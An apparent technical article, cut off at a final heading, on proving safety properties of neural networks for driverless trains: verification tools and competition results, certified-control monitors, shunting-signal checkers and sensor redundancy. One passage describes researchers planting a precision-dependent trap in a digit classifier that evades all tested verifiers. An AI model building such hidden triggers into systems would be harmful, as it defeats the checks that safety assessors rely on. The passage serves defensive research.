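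Siemens and Deutsche Bahn chose a narrower task in their project AutomatedTrain, which moves empty trains to and from their parking tracks at no more than 40 km/h. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain SystemComponents* explains that the existing train control system keeps the trains apart, so the obstacle detector doesn't have to recognise other trains. The detector also needs only a short range, because at 40 km/h a train with the brakes assumed above stops in 62 metres. These restrictions reduce the need for obstacle detection, as platform doors do in a metro. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Vehicle Conversion AutomatedTrain* (2026), the detector on one of the two test trains runs passively during trips on the national network, and the conversion didn't affect the train's existing authorisation.

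Reading signals at full speed is harder. A British driver should be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it, which at 125 mph means from 220 to 440 metres away. In *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, H, McD and colleagues (2025) trained a common type of detector on an open German dataset and tested it on pictures of green signals 400 metres away, but it produced no valid detection. This was a quick check with a dataset made mainly for other tasks, and better-equipped developers would probably do better, but it shows that a general collection of railway images may help little with a particular task.

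As late as September 2026, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues wrote that railways use AI only for functions that are not safety-critical, and gave obstacle detection as an example of a function for which railways don't use it. No European authority appears to have approved a learned detector as the only protection against a driverless train hitting people on an open line. RemODtrAIn, a research project that builds on safe.trAIn and AutomatedTrain, uses AI obstacle detection to support the remote control of trains in depots, according to Railways Africa's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025).

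## What can be proved about a neural network itself

After training, a neural network is a fixed program. Engineers can try to prove properties of it, which researchers call neural network verification. RATP's PERF method similarly proves properties of code that a supplier has already written. The proof concerns only the finished network, so it doesn't matter how the network acquired its weights. But engineers still need a property precise enough to prove, and an obstacle detector lacks one.

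### A proof with two hidden units

Each unit in a network calculates a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function. Verification research mostly deals with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

To verify a network, engineers choose a region of inputs and a property of the output, then try to prove that every input in the region gives an output with that property. An input in the region whose output lacks the property is a counterexample.

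Suppose a train has two speed sensors, with readings *u* and *v* in metres per second. A small network with two hidden units, *p* and *q*, calculates how far apart the readings are:

p = max(0, u − v)

q = max(0, v − u)

y = p + q

Both readings lie between 10 and 12, and the engineers want to prove that *y* is at most 5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity in turn:

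| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| u − v | 10 − 12 = −2 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| v − u | 10 − 12 = −2 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| p | 0 | 2 |
| q | 0 | 2 |
| y | 0 | 4 |

Since *y* can't exceed 4, the property holds for every pair of readings in the region, however finely the sensors measure.

If the limit is 3 instead, the property is still true, because two readings between 10 and 12 can't differ by more than 2. But a bound of 4 doesn't prove it. The calculation added the highest *p*, which requires *u* = 12 and *v* = 10, to the highest *q*, which requires *u* = 10 and *v* = 12. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call this kind of overestimate the dependency problem in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025).

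The engineers can solve it by splitting the problem into two cases:

- If *u* ≥ *v*, then *u* − *v* lies between 0 and 2, so *p* is at most 2. Since *v* − *u* isn't positive, *q* is 0, and *y* is at most 2.
- If *u* < *v*, the same argument with *p* and *q* exchanged again gives at most 2.

The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

Current tools avoid many splits by calculating with formulas instead of single numbers. Let *d* stand for *u* − *v*. For *d* between −2 and 2, *p* never rises above the straight line (*d* + 2)/2, and *q* never rises above (2 − *d*)/2. Adding the two lines gives

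y ≤ (d + 2)/2 + (2 − d)/2 = 2

Here *d* cancels out, and the bound is exact without any split. In larger networks the lines are looser, so the tools calculate bounds first and split only where the bounds are too weak. This is called branch and bound.

### ACAS Xu

A verification method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, since they couldn't prove the limit of 3. Splitting makes a method complete for ReLU networks, because once a case settles which sums are positive, the network becomes a linear formula that standard algorithms can handle. But a network with 300 hidden units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would also give fast solutions to a large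 class of problems that have no known fast solution.

Reluplex, the method Katz and colleagues developed, puts off splitting as long as possible. It starts from values that may break some of the network's rules and repairs these violations one at a time, using an extended version of the simplex method for linear inequalities. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled all the others.

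Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The developers of ACAS Xu had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about storing it on certified aircraft computers. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that together took less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left", and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

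These inputs have physical meanings, so engineers can write real requirements. One is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and within stated ranges of distance and speed. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the requirement applied, in about eight hours in total. Another requirement took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. In 2026 the French tool PyRAT took less than three seconds per network for what appears to be the same requirement, on different hardware.

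A third property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 networks. Katz and colleagues report that these were later judged acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. As at Roissy, the attempted proof tested the requirement as well as the program. But this also resembles the episode on line 13, where an engineer changed the property to match the code. An assessor would want to see the reasons for accepting the counterexamples.

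Unlike obstacle detectors, ACAS Xu also has an original table that gives an answer for every situation it lists. Engineers could in principle treat this table as an abstract model and check the networks against all of it, which would cover much more than the ten properties researchers usually check.

Even a full proof of this kind would cover only the network's advice, not whether the aircraft collide. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) point out that most research on these networks leaves out the aircraft's movements. They included the movements and found the system unsafe even under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. Safety work on the metros likewise distinguishes proving the control software from proving that trains stay apart, as in the separate proof for the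 Flushing line.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, held in July. Its main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. To settle a problem, a tool had to prove the property or find a counterexample within that problem's time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds with splitting, settled 3,164 problems, or 94%.

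The 94% is somewhat flattering, because nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all of these. Without them its share is 91%. The table gives its results on six of the 24 sets of problems:

| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Controllers with safety certificates | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
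| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| General image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 2,700–12,288 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. For example, some problems for the largest network, VGG16, allow only one pixel to change. The organisers of several sets also removed easy problems in advance, so the shares don't show how often a proof would succeed on ordinary images.

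α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, when it settled 2,575 problems in a main track with 16 sets, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The problems changed between the two years, so the totals don't measure progress.

### Wrong answers from the verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer in the 2026 main track. α,β-CROWN gave one, NeuralSAT gave 94, and a new tool called Agate gave 955. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The organisers' totals combine false proofs, which could let a dangerous network into service, with invalid counterexamples, which only waste an engineer's time.

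The competition can also miss false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, tries many inputs and may report a property as proved when it finds no violation. Its developer calls such results unsound, but the organisers counted 204 of them as correct.

A result on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, is harder to judge. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT may have a much better method for these networks. But on the CIFAR-100 classifiers it settled only 49 problems, compared with 160 for α,β-CROWN, and it gave ten wrong answers on other problem sets. The designers of the transformer problems had removed most of those with known counterexamples, and warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound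 tools.

To test soundness better, another test set includes hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these and PyRAT only seven, though PyRAT gave no wrong answers. A failed search for counterexamples is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Nobody proved Atelier B's prover correct either, but it has had decades of use and expert review. An assessor would need some comparable reason to trust a new verifier, and one good competition result isn't enough.

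### Local robustness

Most of the image problems in the competition concern local robustness. Engineers take one image, *x\**, and try to prove that no small change to its pixels changes the network's answer:

∀x · (|xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i) ⇒ label(x) = label(x*)

A common value of ε is 1/255, or one step on the usual brightness scale. The property can be stated precisely without defining what a person is. It protects against sensor noise and against an attacker who changes pixels too slightly for anyone to notice.

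Robustness doesn't require the label to be right. If the network labels a picture of a person "clear", a proof of robustness shows that it also labels all the slightly altered versions that the proof covers "clear". A program that answers "clear" to every image is robust for any ε. Developers can check the original picture's label by hand, but the proof then extends their judgement only to nearly identical pictures.

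There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, the size used in the earlier example. A proof that allows each pixel of one image to change by up to two steps in either direction covers at most 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁹⁹⁰, of them. That is more than any test could cover, but only about one in 10¹⁷⁰⁹² of all the possible images, and those covered look almost the same to a human. A photograph taken a second later from a moving train would usually fall outside this set, because every edge in the picture would have shifted.

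One set of problems in the competition replaces pixel changes with camera movements, which is closer to what a train needs. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems in this set. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a train at 40 km/h covers in about a millionth of a second.

Training a network so that its robustness can be proved tends to make it less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers to make such proofs possible. His standard-size network for the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, trained for changes of up to 2/255, labelled 84% of the test images correctly, and for 66% of the images a tool could also prove that the correct label was robust. With changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of the same images correctly. A railway is unlikely to accept a detector that missed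 many more people in exchange for a proof that its answers were stable.

### Traffic signs, obstacles and taxiways

None of the competition's 30 sets of problems, including those outside the main track, concerns a railway. Railway perception still lacks much of the groundwork for such proofs. The field's first benchmark suite, *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, appeared in April 2026. It provides datasets and test procedures for tasks such as detecting tracks, objects and encroaching vegetation. It measures performance on examples.

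The traffic sign classifiers are the closest match to a network that reads railway signals. They label between 82% and 96% of German test images correctly, but no tool proved any of their 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. The permitted changes to the images ranged from 1 to 15, presumably out of 255 brightness steps. These networks restrict most weights to +1 or −1 to save memory, which may make them unusually fragile, so the result doesn't show that all sign classifiers would do as badly.

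Object detection gave better results. The goal was to prove that after a small change to the image, at least one of the boxes the network draws still identifies the same object. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases, but the network is a much reduced version of YOLO, a common detector, and works on images of 52 by 52 pixels.

Two other sets of problems come closer to a real specification for a camera. In one, researchers connected an image generator to a network that estimates the distance of a vehicle ahead. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and produces a matching picture. Engineers can then require the estimate to be close to the true value for every distance in a given range. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 such problems, proving eight and finding counterexamples to 12. The other set treats an aircraft's taxiing controller in a similar way, with the aircraft's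 position and heading as inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all 60 problems.

This approach lets engineers state the property to be proved in metres instead of pixels, as the specification of an obstacle detector requires. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover people in fog if the generator never draws them. The engineers would have to record the generator's realism as an assumption and find evidence for it, and safe.trAIn could not show that its synthetic images represented real ones closely enough.

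### Proofs about real numbers, computers with rounding

Proofs about neural networks usually treat the weights and sums as exact real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds them. Because of this rounding, the result can depend on the order of addition. In the earlier example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ before subtracting 10¹⁶ gave 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors add many terms in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once.

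Szász and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added units that compute sums of this kind, whose results switched the network between normal and wrong answers. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another was 0.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten. None of the ten verifier set-ups they tried on the altered networks detected the precision-based trap.

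These networks were sabotaged, but in an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the output only slightly. Even a slight change matters if the output is close to the limit in the property. In the 2025 competition, the same counterexample violated a property on one computer but not on another. In 2026 the organisers fixed the software version and tightened the rules for accepting counterexamples, but they acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the details of the calculation.

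Szász and colleagues suggest two ways to close the gap. If the computer always adds in the same order, a verifier can follow that order and apply the same rounding. Alternatively, developers can use fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already suggested quantized networks, which avoid floating-point numbers. The Roissy developers did much the same when they excluded floating-point arithmetic and ran the vital software as one uninterruptible task.

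Proving the network's actual program code correct would be more direct, and the nearest equivalent to PERF. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 examples of neural network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. The verifiers often gave wrong results and couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

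### Which of the metro's guarantees have a counterpart

| Guarantee in the metro | Counterpart for a neural network |
|---|---|
| A stated property holds for every permitted input | Available for small networks with physical inputs; for cameras, only near chosen pictures or for generated ones |
| An invariant holds after any number of cycles | Available for small controllers, given a correct model of the system they control |
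| The code conforms to a complete specification | Possible only where a full reference exists, such as the ACAS Xu table |
| The computer runs the program that engineers proved | Requires control over rounding and the order of calculation |
| An independent program checks the proof | Possible, but not yet a requirement in the competition |

The controllers with safety certificates are the closest counterpart to an invariant in B. A second network, the certificate, marks out a set of safe states. The tool must prove that every state in the set respects the safety limits and that the controller never takes the system out of the set. The proof must cover a whole bounded range of states, not just those near some examples. α,β-CROWN proved this for six networks and disproved it for six others (see the table of results). A network that regulated a train's speed could suit this method, since it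 would need only a few inputs, such as speed, distance and slope. The proof would still depend on a correct model of the brakes.

Independent checking of proofs is less developed for neural networks. RATP's solver logs each proof so that another program can check it, whereas most network verifiers in the competition only report that a property holds. Some researchers have built tools that produce checkable proofs, and Ladner and colleagues make such proofs a long-term goal for the competition.

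Retraining a network invalidates any proof about it, but engineers can run the verifier again without writing a new proof. For a network the size of those in ACAS Xu, this may take minutes. If the property no longer holds, the verifier may return a counterexample, which the engineers can add to the training data before retraining the network again.

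## A proven controller around an unproven network

The vital code in a metro already works beside routines that nobody has proved, and its proof holds whatever those routines return. Engineers can treat a neural network the same way. The network might propose that the next 200 metres of track are clear, and a small, conventionally written program, the safety controller, then accepts, limits or rejects the proposal.

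Detectors in the track reported whether the next block was occupied, and the metro's code could use this independent information to refuse a departure. An open line has no detectors for people, so the controller needs either its own sensor or evidence that the network supplies with its answer.

### Evidence that a small program can check

Aircraft already back up a complex controller with a simpler one. The Boeing 777's backup is based on the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within the limits of that earlier design. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that this arrangement doesn't work as well for self-driving cars, where interpreting the sensor data is harder than controlling the vehicle. A backup that interpreted camera images well enough would probably need a neural network too, which nobody could prove correct either.

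In one proposal, the main program hands over a certificate with each action, and a small monitor checks it. The certificate contains sensor readings that show the action is safe. The main program selects these readings, and the sensor digitally signs them. Checking a certificate can be much easier than producing one, just as checking a solved sudoku is easier than solving it.

Jackson and colleagues' main example uses lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. A reflection from 60 metres away is physical evidence that the line from the scanner to that point is empty. If enough of these lines cross the lane close together, no large obstacle can fit between them. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points extend to the edges of the lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough. They proved the monitor's 32 lines of code by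 hand. The main program, which filters out reflections from snowflakes, has 2,162 lines.

They tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti. When they altered the main program to discard the points on the cables too, the grid was left with holes, and the monitor did not let the car continue.

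The paper's guarantee is slightly too strong. Suppose the rows of points are 20 centimetres apart and a point may lie up to 5 centimetres above or below its row. The paper adds these figures and concludes that the monitor excludes any sufficiently wide obstacle more than 25 centimetres high. But the deviation has to be counted twice, because the upper row's points could all be 5 centimetres too high and the lower row's all 5 centimetres too low. The gap would then be 30 centimetres, enough for an obstacle 28 centimetres high. The proof of the code is still valid, because it shows only that the monitor performs the listed checks. As in the metros, the error is in the step from the checks to the real world.

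### Lecomte's controller for free track

Lecomte (2025), in *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs*, applies the idea to trains. A convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, proposes a path along the track. A controller developed in B then checks whether the path is physically and geometrically plausible. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, gives the steps of what appears to be the same system, which CLEARSY studied for the International Union of Railways:

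1. The network receives an image from a front camera and marks the two rails of the track it classifies as free.
2. The controller receives an image from a second camera and looks for the edges of rails, but only along the marked lines.
3. The controller checks that the lines could be parallel rails 1,435 millimetres apart, with no curve or slope beyond the permitted limits.
4. The controller calculates the distance to the end of the path and passes it to the train. If a check fails, it passes on a distance of zero.

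The second camera also exposes camera faults. If one camera has shifted in its mounting, the lines from its image won't match the rails in the other camera's image.

The gauge check relies on simple geometry. Suppose a camera looks horizontally along straight, level track from a height *h* above the rails, and its focal length is *f*, measured in pixels. For rails at distance *Z*:

gap between the rails in the image = f × 1.435 / Z

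depth below the horizon = f × h / Z

The gap between the rails in the image, divided by their depth below the horizon, is 1.435/*h* at any distance, where 1.435 metres is the track gauge and *h* is the camera's height in metres. For a camera 2.87 metres up, the gap must be half the depth. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, rails 100 metres away appear 57.4 pixels below the horizon and 28.7 pixels apart. If the network has marked the edges of a service road 3 metres wide, the gap at that depth is 60 pixels, and the controller rejects the path. Slopes change the ratio, so the controller has to accept a range of values.

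The gap also gives the distance, which in this example is 2,870 divided by the gap in pixels. At 100 metres, an error of one pixel changes the result by about 4 metres. At 400 metres the gap is only 7.2 pixels, and measuring it one pixel too small gives 465 metres. The controller must therefore subtract a margin from the estimate, and that margin grows quickly with distance. Henon reports poor accuracy at long range, because the cameras in the demonstration had no zoom.

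CLEARSY trained the network on only 650 images from a train simulation game and reached an accuracy of about 90%. This hardly matters for a demonstration, because the safety argument puts no requirement on the network.

### The theorem, and two wrong paths that pass

Henon states the main safety property, P1, as "the output distance shall always be lower than the actual free track distance". It rests on four others:

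| Property | Content | Kind of support it needs |
|---|---|---|
| P2 | Every path the controller accepts is free track | Facts about railways |
| P2th | The formulas give the correct distance | Geometry |
| P2code | The program implements the formulas | Proof in B |
| P2hard | The computer executes the program correctly | A safety-grade computer |

P2code is the part that B can establish. Let *p* be the proposed path, *i* the second camera's image and *d* the output distance. The theorem then has roughly this form:

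∀p, i · d > 0 ⇒ edges(p, i) ∧ gauge(p) ∧ parallel(p) ∧ curve(p) ∧ slope(p) ∧ d ≤ end(p)

The statement covers every path *p*, including those from a badly trained or sabotaged network, so developers can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

P2 is much harder to support. Henon argues that only free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart in front of the train. At least two situations cast doubt on this.

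Suppose the track divides at a switch that is set to the right. A wagon stands on the right branch, and the left branch is empty. The network marks the left branch. The controller accepts it because it has the correct gauge and a permitted curve, and reports 150 metres of free track. The train then runs towards the wagon. Henon notes that multiple tracks need additional treatment. The controller could, for example, get the position of the switch from the interlocking.

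Now suppose a person is standing midway between the rails, and the network overlooks them and marks the rails as free far beyond. If the second camera is in the middle of the cab, 2.87 metres above the rails, its lines of sight to the two rails converge towards the camera. At the height of the person's shoulders, about 1.4 metres, they are this far apart:

1.435 × (1 − 1.4 / 2.87) ≈ 0.74 metres

A person half a metre wide fits between the rails and hides neither of them at any distance. The controller searches only along the marked lines, so it finds both rails, confirms the gauge and accepts the path. The person would hide part of one rail from a camera mounted half a metre to one side, so the camera's position becomes a safety assumption. The controller could also examine the space between the rails, but then it would need a rule to distinguish a person from sleepers, leaves and shadows.

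CLEARSY writes in *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) that safety relies solely on the controller. This is true of the software, but much also depends on P2, as the example of the person between the rails shows. Lecomte, more cautious than his company, calls the controller ongoing work and says that it does not address the full certification process.

### Signals in a shunting yard

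Researchers at the University of Düsseldorf, where ProB was developed, have measured how such an arrangement performs at recognising German shunting signals, where two similar shapes at different angles mean "stop" or "proceed". In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) added a checker to the YOLOv8 detector. The certificate consists of the image, the detector's answer and a box around the supposed signal.

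The checker uses conventional image processing to find outlines in the box. Two of them must have similar areas and angles and must not overlap. For a stop signal, they must also lie within 18 degrees of horizontal. Roßbach and Leuschel tested three sizes of network on 28,283 artificial images, made by pasting 43,638 signals into views from drivers' cabs:

| Network | Correct detections without / with checker | False detections without / with checker |
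|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million parameters | 25,514 / 21,714 | 4,597 / 2 |
| 11.2 million parameters | 26,790 / 22,831 | 3,545 / 3 |
| 25.9 million parameters | 22,728 / 20,460 | 5,944 / 0 |

The checker removed all but five of the 14,086 false detections. One of those five met every condition for a stop signal without being one. But even the best network had missed 39% of the signals, and the checker raised this to 48% by wrongly rejecting some correct detections.

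Nobody had proved that the checker, a Python prototype, met its specification. Such a proof would be worth little until the specification is corrected, because one condition, as printed, compares the area of an outline with the height of the image.

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues connected the network and the checker to a B model of a shunting yard. Their earlier verification of the steering system had assumed perfect perception, but here the real network supplied the detections. At each step, the simulation chose a video image that matched the train's position and the state of the signals, passed it to the network and updated the model. It then moved the train with a probability of 75%, and otherwise changed something in the yard, such as a signal.

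They also added a safety shield, a part of the B model that blocks unsafe actions. The shield had a map of the signals. It ignored detections anywhere else, and if the network found no signal where the map showed one, it stopped the train. Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations of each combination:

| Shield | Signals checked | Distance travelled | Runs without a dangerous situation | False detections | Correct detections |
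|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 6.4 | 100% | 500 | none |
| No | All except stop signals | 6.1 | 100% | 500 | none |
| No | All | 221.2 | 63.2% | 0 | 2,335 |
| Yes | None | 247.8 | 82.8% | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Yes | All except stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| Yes | All | 216.8 | 63.0% | 0 | 2,094 |

In the first row, the train was perfectly safe because it stopped almost at once for a stop signal that didn't exist. The checker removed these false signals and let the train move, but more than a third of the runs were then dangerous. With the shield alone, 17% of runs were dangerous, and adding the full checker raised this to 37%.

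Gruteser and colleagues traced the problem to the checker rejecting correct detections. For example, a train might recognise a "proceed" signal that then changed back to "stop". The network recognised the change, but the checker rejected the detection. The shield no longer intervened because the train had already found a signal at that position, so the train ran past the stop signal.

Exempting "stop" signals from the check avoided most of the damage, because rejecting one can let a train go when it should stop, while rejecting a "proceed" signal can only delay it. The remaining difference between 82.8% and 80.4% could easily be due to chance in 500 runs.

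Under a stricter rule, the train could pass a signal only while the controller holds a recent, accepted "proceed" for it. Missed and rejected signals would then cause only delays. The dangerous error would be a false "proceed", and the checker is good at removing false detections. These figures don't describe a finished product, since the network was custom and the images came from videos, not from train journeys. But the experiment shows that adding a second safety mechanism can make the whole system less safe, which testing each part separately might not have revealed.

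### Obstacles the network never reports

The stricter rule works for signals because a map shows where to expect them, but no map shows where a person will step onto the track. The checker can examine the box the network draws around a person who isn't there, but it has no box to examine when the network misses someone. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) similarly argues that in cars, a simpler monitor can detect only some of the main system's errors, and that checking for missed objects requires a redundant sensor.

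The lidar certificate's monitor did notice the missing cables, but there the main program had to prove that the space was empty, and every point in its proof was a measured distance. A camera pixel records only colour and brightness, so even a complete image doesn't show that space is empty.

Jackson and colleagues encountered this limit with lane markings. In some Tesla incidents, the car apparently mistook a band of sunlight on a concrete barrier for a lane line. To reproduce this, they laid one strip of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, so that from the camera's position the two looked like an ordinary lane. A monitor that also used lidar rejected the lane because one line wasn't on the ground. However, this monitor relied on the main program for the ground's position, and nothing checked whether that position was correct.

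A conventional program that reads lidar data can also miss obstacles. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, tested such a program on a simulated shunting locomotive in Munich, in clear weather at midday. The program groups nearby lidar points into objects and stops the train if an object intrudes on its path. The obstacles were cubes with edges from 0.5 to 3 metres rather than models of people and animals, so the test didn't depend on a list of possible obstacles.

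The program detected cubes smaller than 2 metres reliably but missed larger ones, including those about as wide as a freight wagon, because its default settings didn't group their points into one object. It also stopped for objects on the neighbouring track because its map described 1.5 kilometres of track with only 27 points, about one every 58 metres. On a curve with a 300-metre radius, a straight line between two such points is up to 1.4 metres from the real track. Both faults are easy to correct once known, unlike most errors in a neural network, but until the first was corrected, a train with this program as its backup would have run into a wagon.

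### Why independent sensors fail together

An additional sensor helps most when it fails at different times from the others. In Gleirscher and colleagues' paired design, the train uses the shorter distance if both programs report an obstacle, and the detector reports a fault if the two disagree for long.

If each of two detectors misses a share *p* of obstacles, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss the same obstacle with this probability:

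p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With *p* at one in 1,000, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the chance that both detectors fail from one in a million to 11 in a million. Testers would need an enormous number of encounters to notice such a small correlation, so they can't rely on measuring it and have to look for causes of failure that the detectors share.

Neural networks can share weaknesses even when their inputs differ. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested networks on views of the same three-dimensional digits from different directions, and concluded that their errors can't be assumed to be independent. The paper cautions that its results don't directly apply to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar.

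Those sensors do have different physical weaknesses. Glare affects cameras, and fog scatters lidar's laser light. Radar works in poor light and most weather, but it can show objects that aren't there when its signal bounces off several surfaces. Yet *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes of failure that apply to more than one type of sensor. Temperature changes can upset the calibration of both lidar and radar. Rain and fog degrade cameras and lidar together. If two sensors' clocks drift apart, the combined picture can put a moving person in the wrong place even when each sensor works perfectly.

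Possenti and colleagues have published a tool with 94 routines that imitate such faults in recorded data, so engineers can test what happens when several occur together. The tool doesn't show how often they occur together on a railway, which engineers would need to know to calculate a failure rate.

Placing the second sensor beside the track removes some shared causes of failure, such as a dirty windscreen or a power failure on the train. CLEARSY (2026) is developing a radar for light rail that compares a section of track with a reference image and reports it as free or occupied. The radar needs no definition of a person, because anything new counts as an obstacle. The EU project SMART2 combined sensors on the train with trackside equipment and drones on 5 kilometres of track in Serbia, according to CORDIS's *improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*. Trackside sensors are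 most practical at places like level crossings, because equipping a whole line with them would bring back much of the cost that on-board detection was supposed to avoid.

### Limits that don't depend on the network

Some guarantees hold even if every detector fails. If engineers limit a network to driving below 25 km/h between two given points, proven train protection like the metros' can enforce both limits whatever the network does.

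Such limits are part of the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system may run. A train that leaves the domain must return to it or fall back to a lower-risk mode, as Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon (2024) explain in *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations*. The domain differs from the full range of conditions on the line. H and colleagues recommend first modelling all the hazards that any train would meet on a particular route, because developers may otherwise describe only the conditions their system can handle.

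In May 2025, the German standards body DIN published *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025), which sets out how to describe these domains. It sorts conditions into scenery, environment and moving elements, and its table of contents includes strategies for testing and for monitoring the domain in operation. It doesn't set limits for particular routes, and it expressly excludes requirements for safety functions such as detecting people in a danger area. A manufacturer can therefore use it to state that a train runs only in daylight below 25 km/h, but has to justify those limits some other way.

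For speed, the justification starts with the stopping distance. Suppose tests support detection up to 200 metres, the brakes take effect 2 seconds after an obstacle comes into range, and the train then slows by 1 metre per second every second. At a speed of *v* metres per second, it needs 2*v* + *v*²/2 metres to stop:

| | 25 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the brakes take effect | 13.9 m | 55.6 m |
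| Braking distance | 24.1 m | 385.8 m |
| Total | 38.0 m | 441.4 m |
| Left over from a range of 200 m | 162.0 m | −241.4 m |
| Total if the brakes are half as strong | 62.1 m | 827.2 m |

At 25 km/h, the train can easily stop in time, even with weak brakes. At 100 km/h, if an obstacle is first detected 200 metres away, the train would still be travelling at about 79 km/h when it hit it. Even a range of 400 metres would be too short, and the detector tested by H and colleagues found no signals at that distance. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon therefore consider on-board perception suitable only for trains running on sight, or for special cases such as entering a station.

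With a sensor range of 200 metres, the train can stop in time from at most about 65 km/h. If fog reduces the range to 50 metres, that speed falls to just under 30 km/h. A use case in Europe's Rail's *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (2025) adapts the train's maximum speed to visibility in this way. But the limit then depends on an estimate of the sensor's range. Vital equipment supplies the train's speed and position, whereas a sensor that overestimates its range in fog would set the limit too high. A fixed limit is therefore easier to guarantee.

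Low speed limits the damage in a collision even if the network fails, because a train at 25 km/h has one-sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 100 km/h. It doesn't make the network more reliable, and a train that needs 38 metres to stop still can't stop in time for a person who steps onto the track 20 metres ahead.

### False stops, and stops that aren't safe

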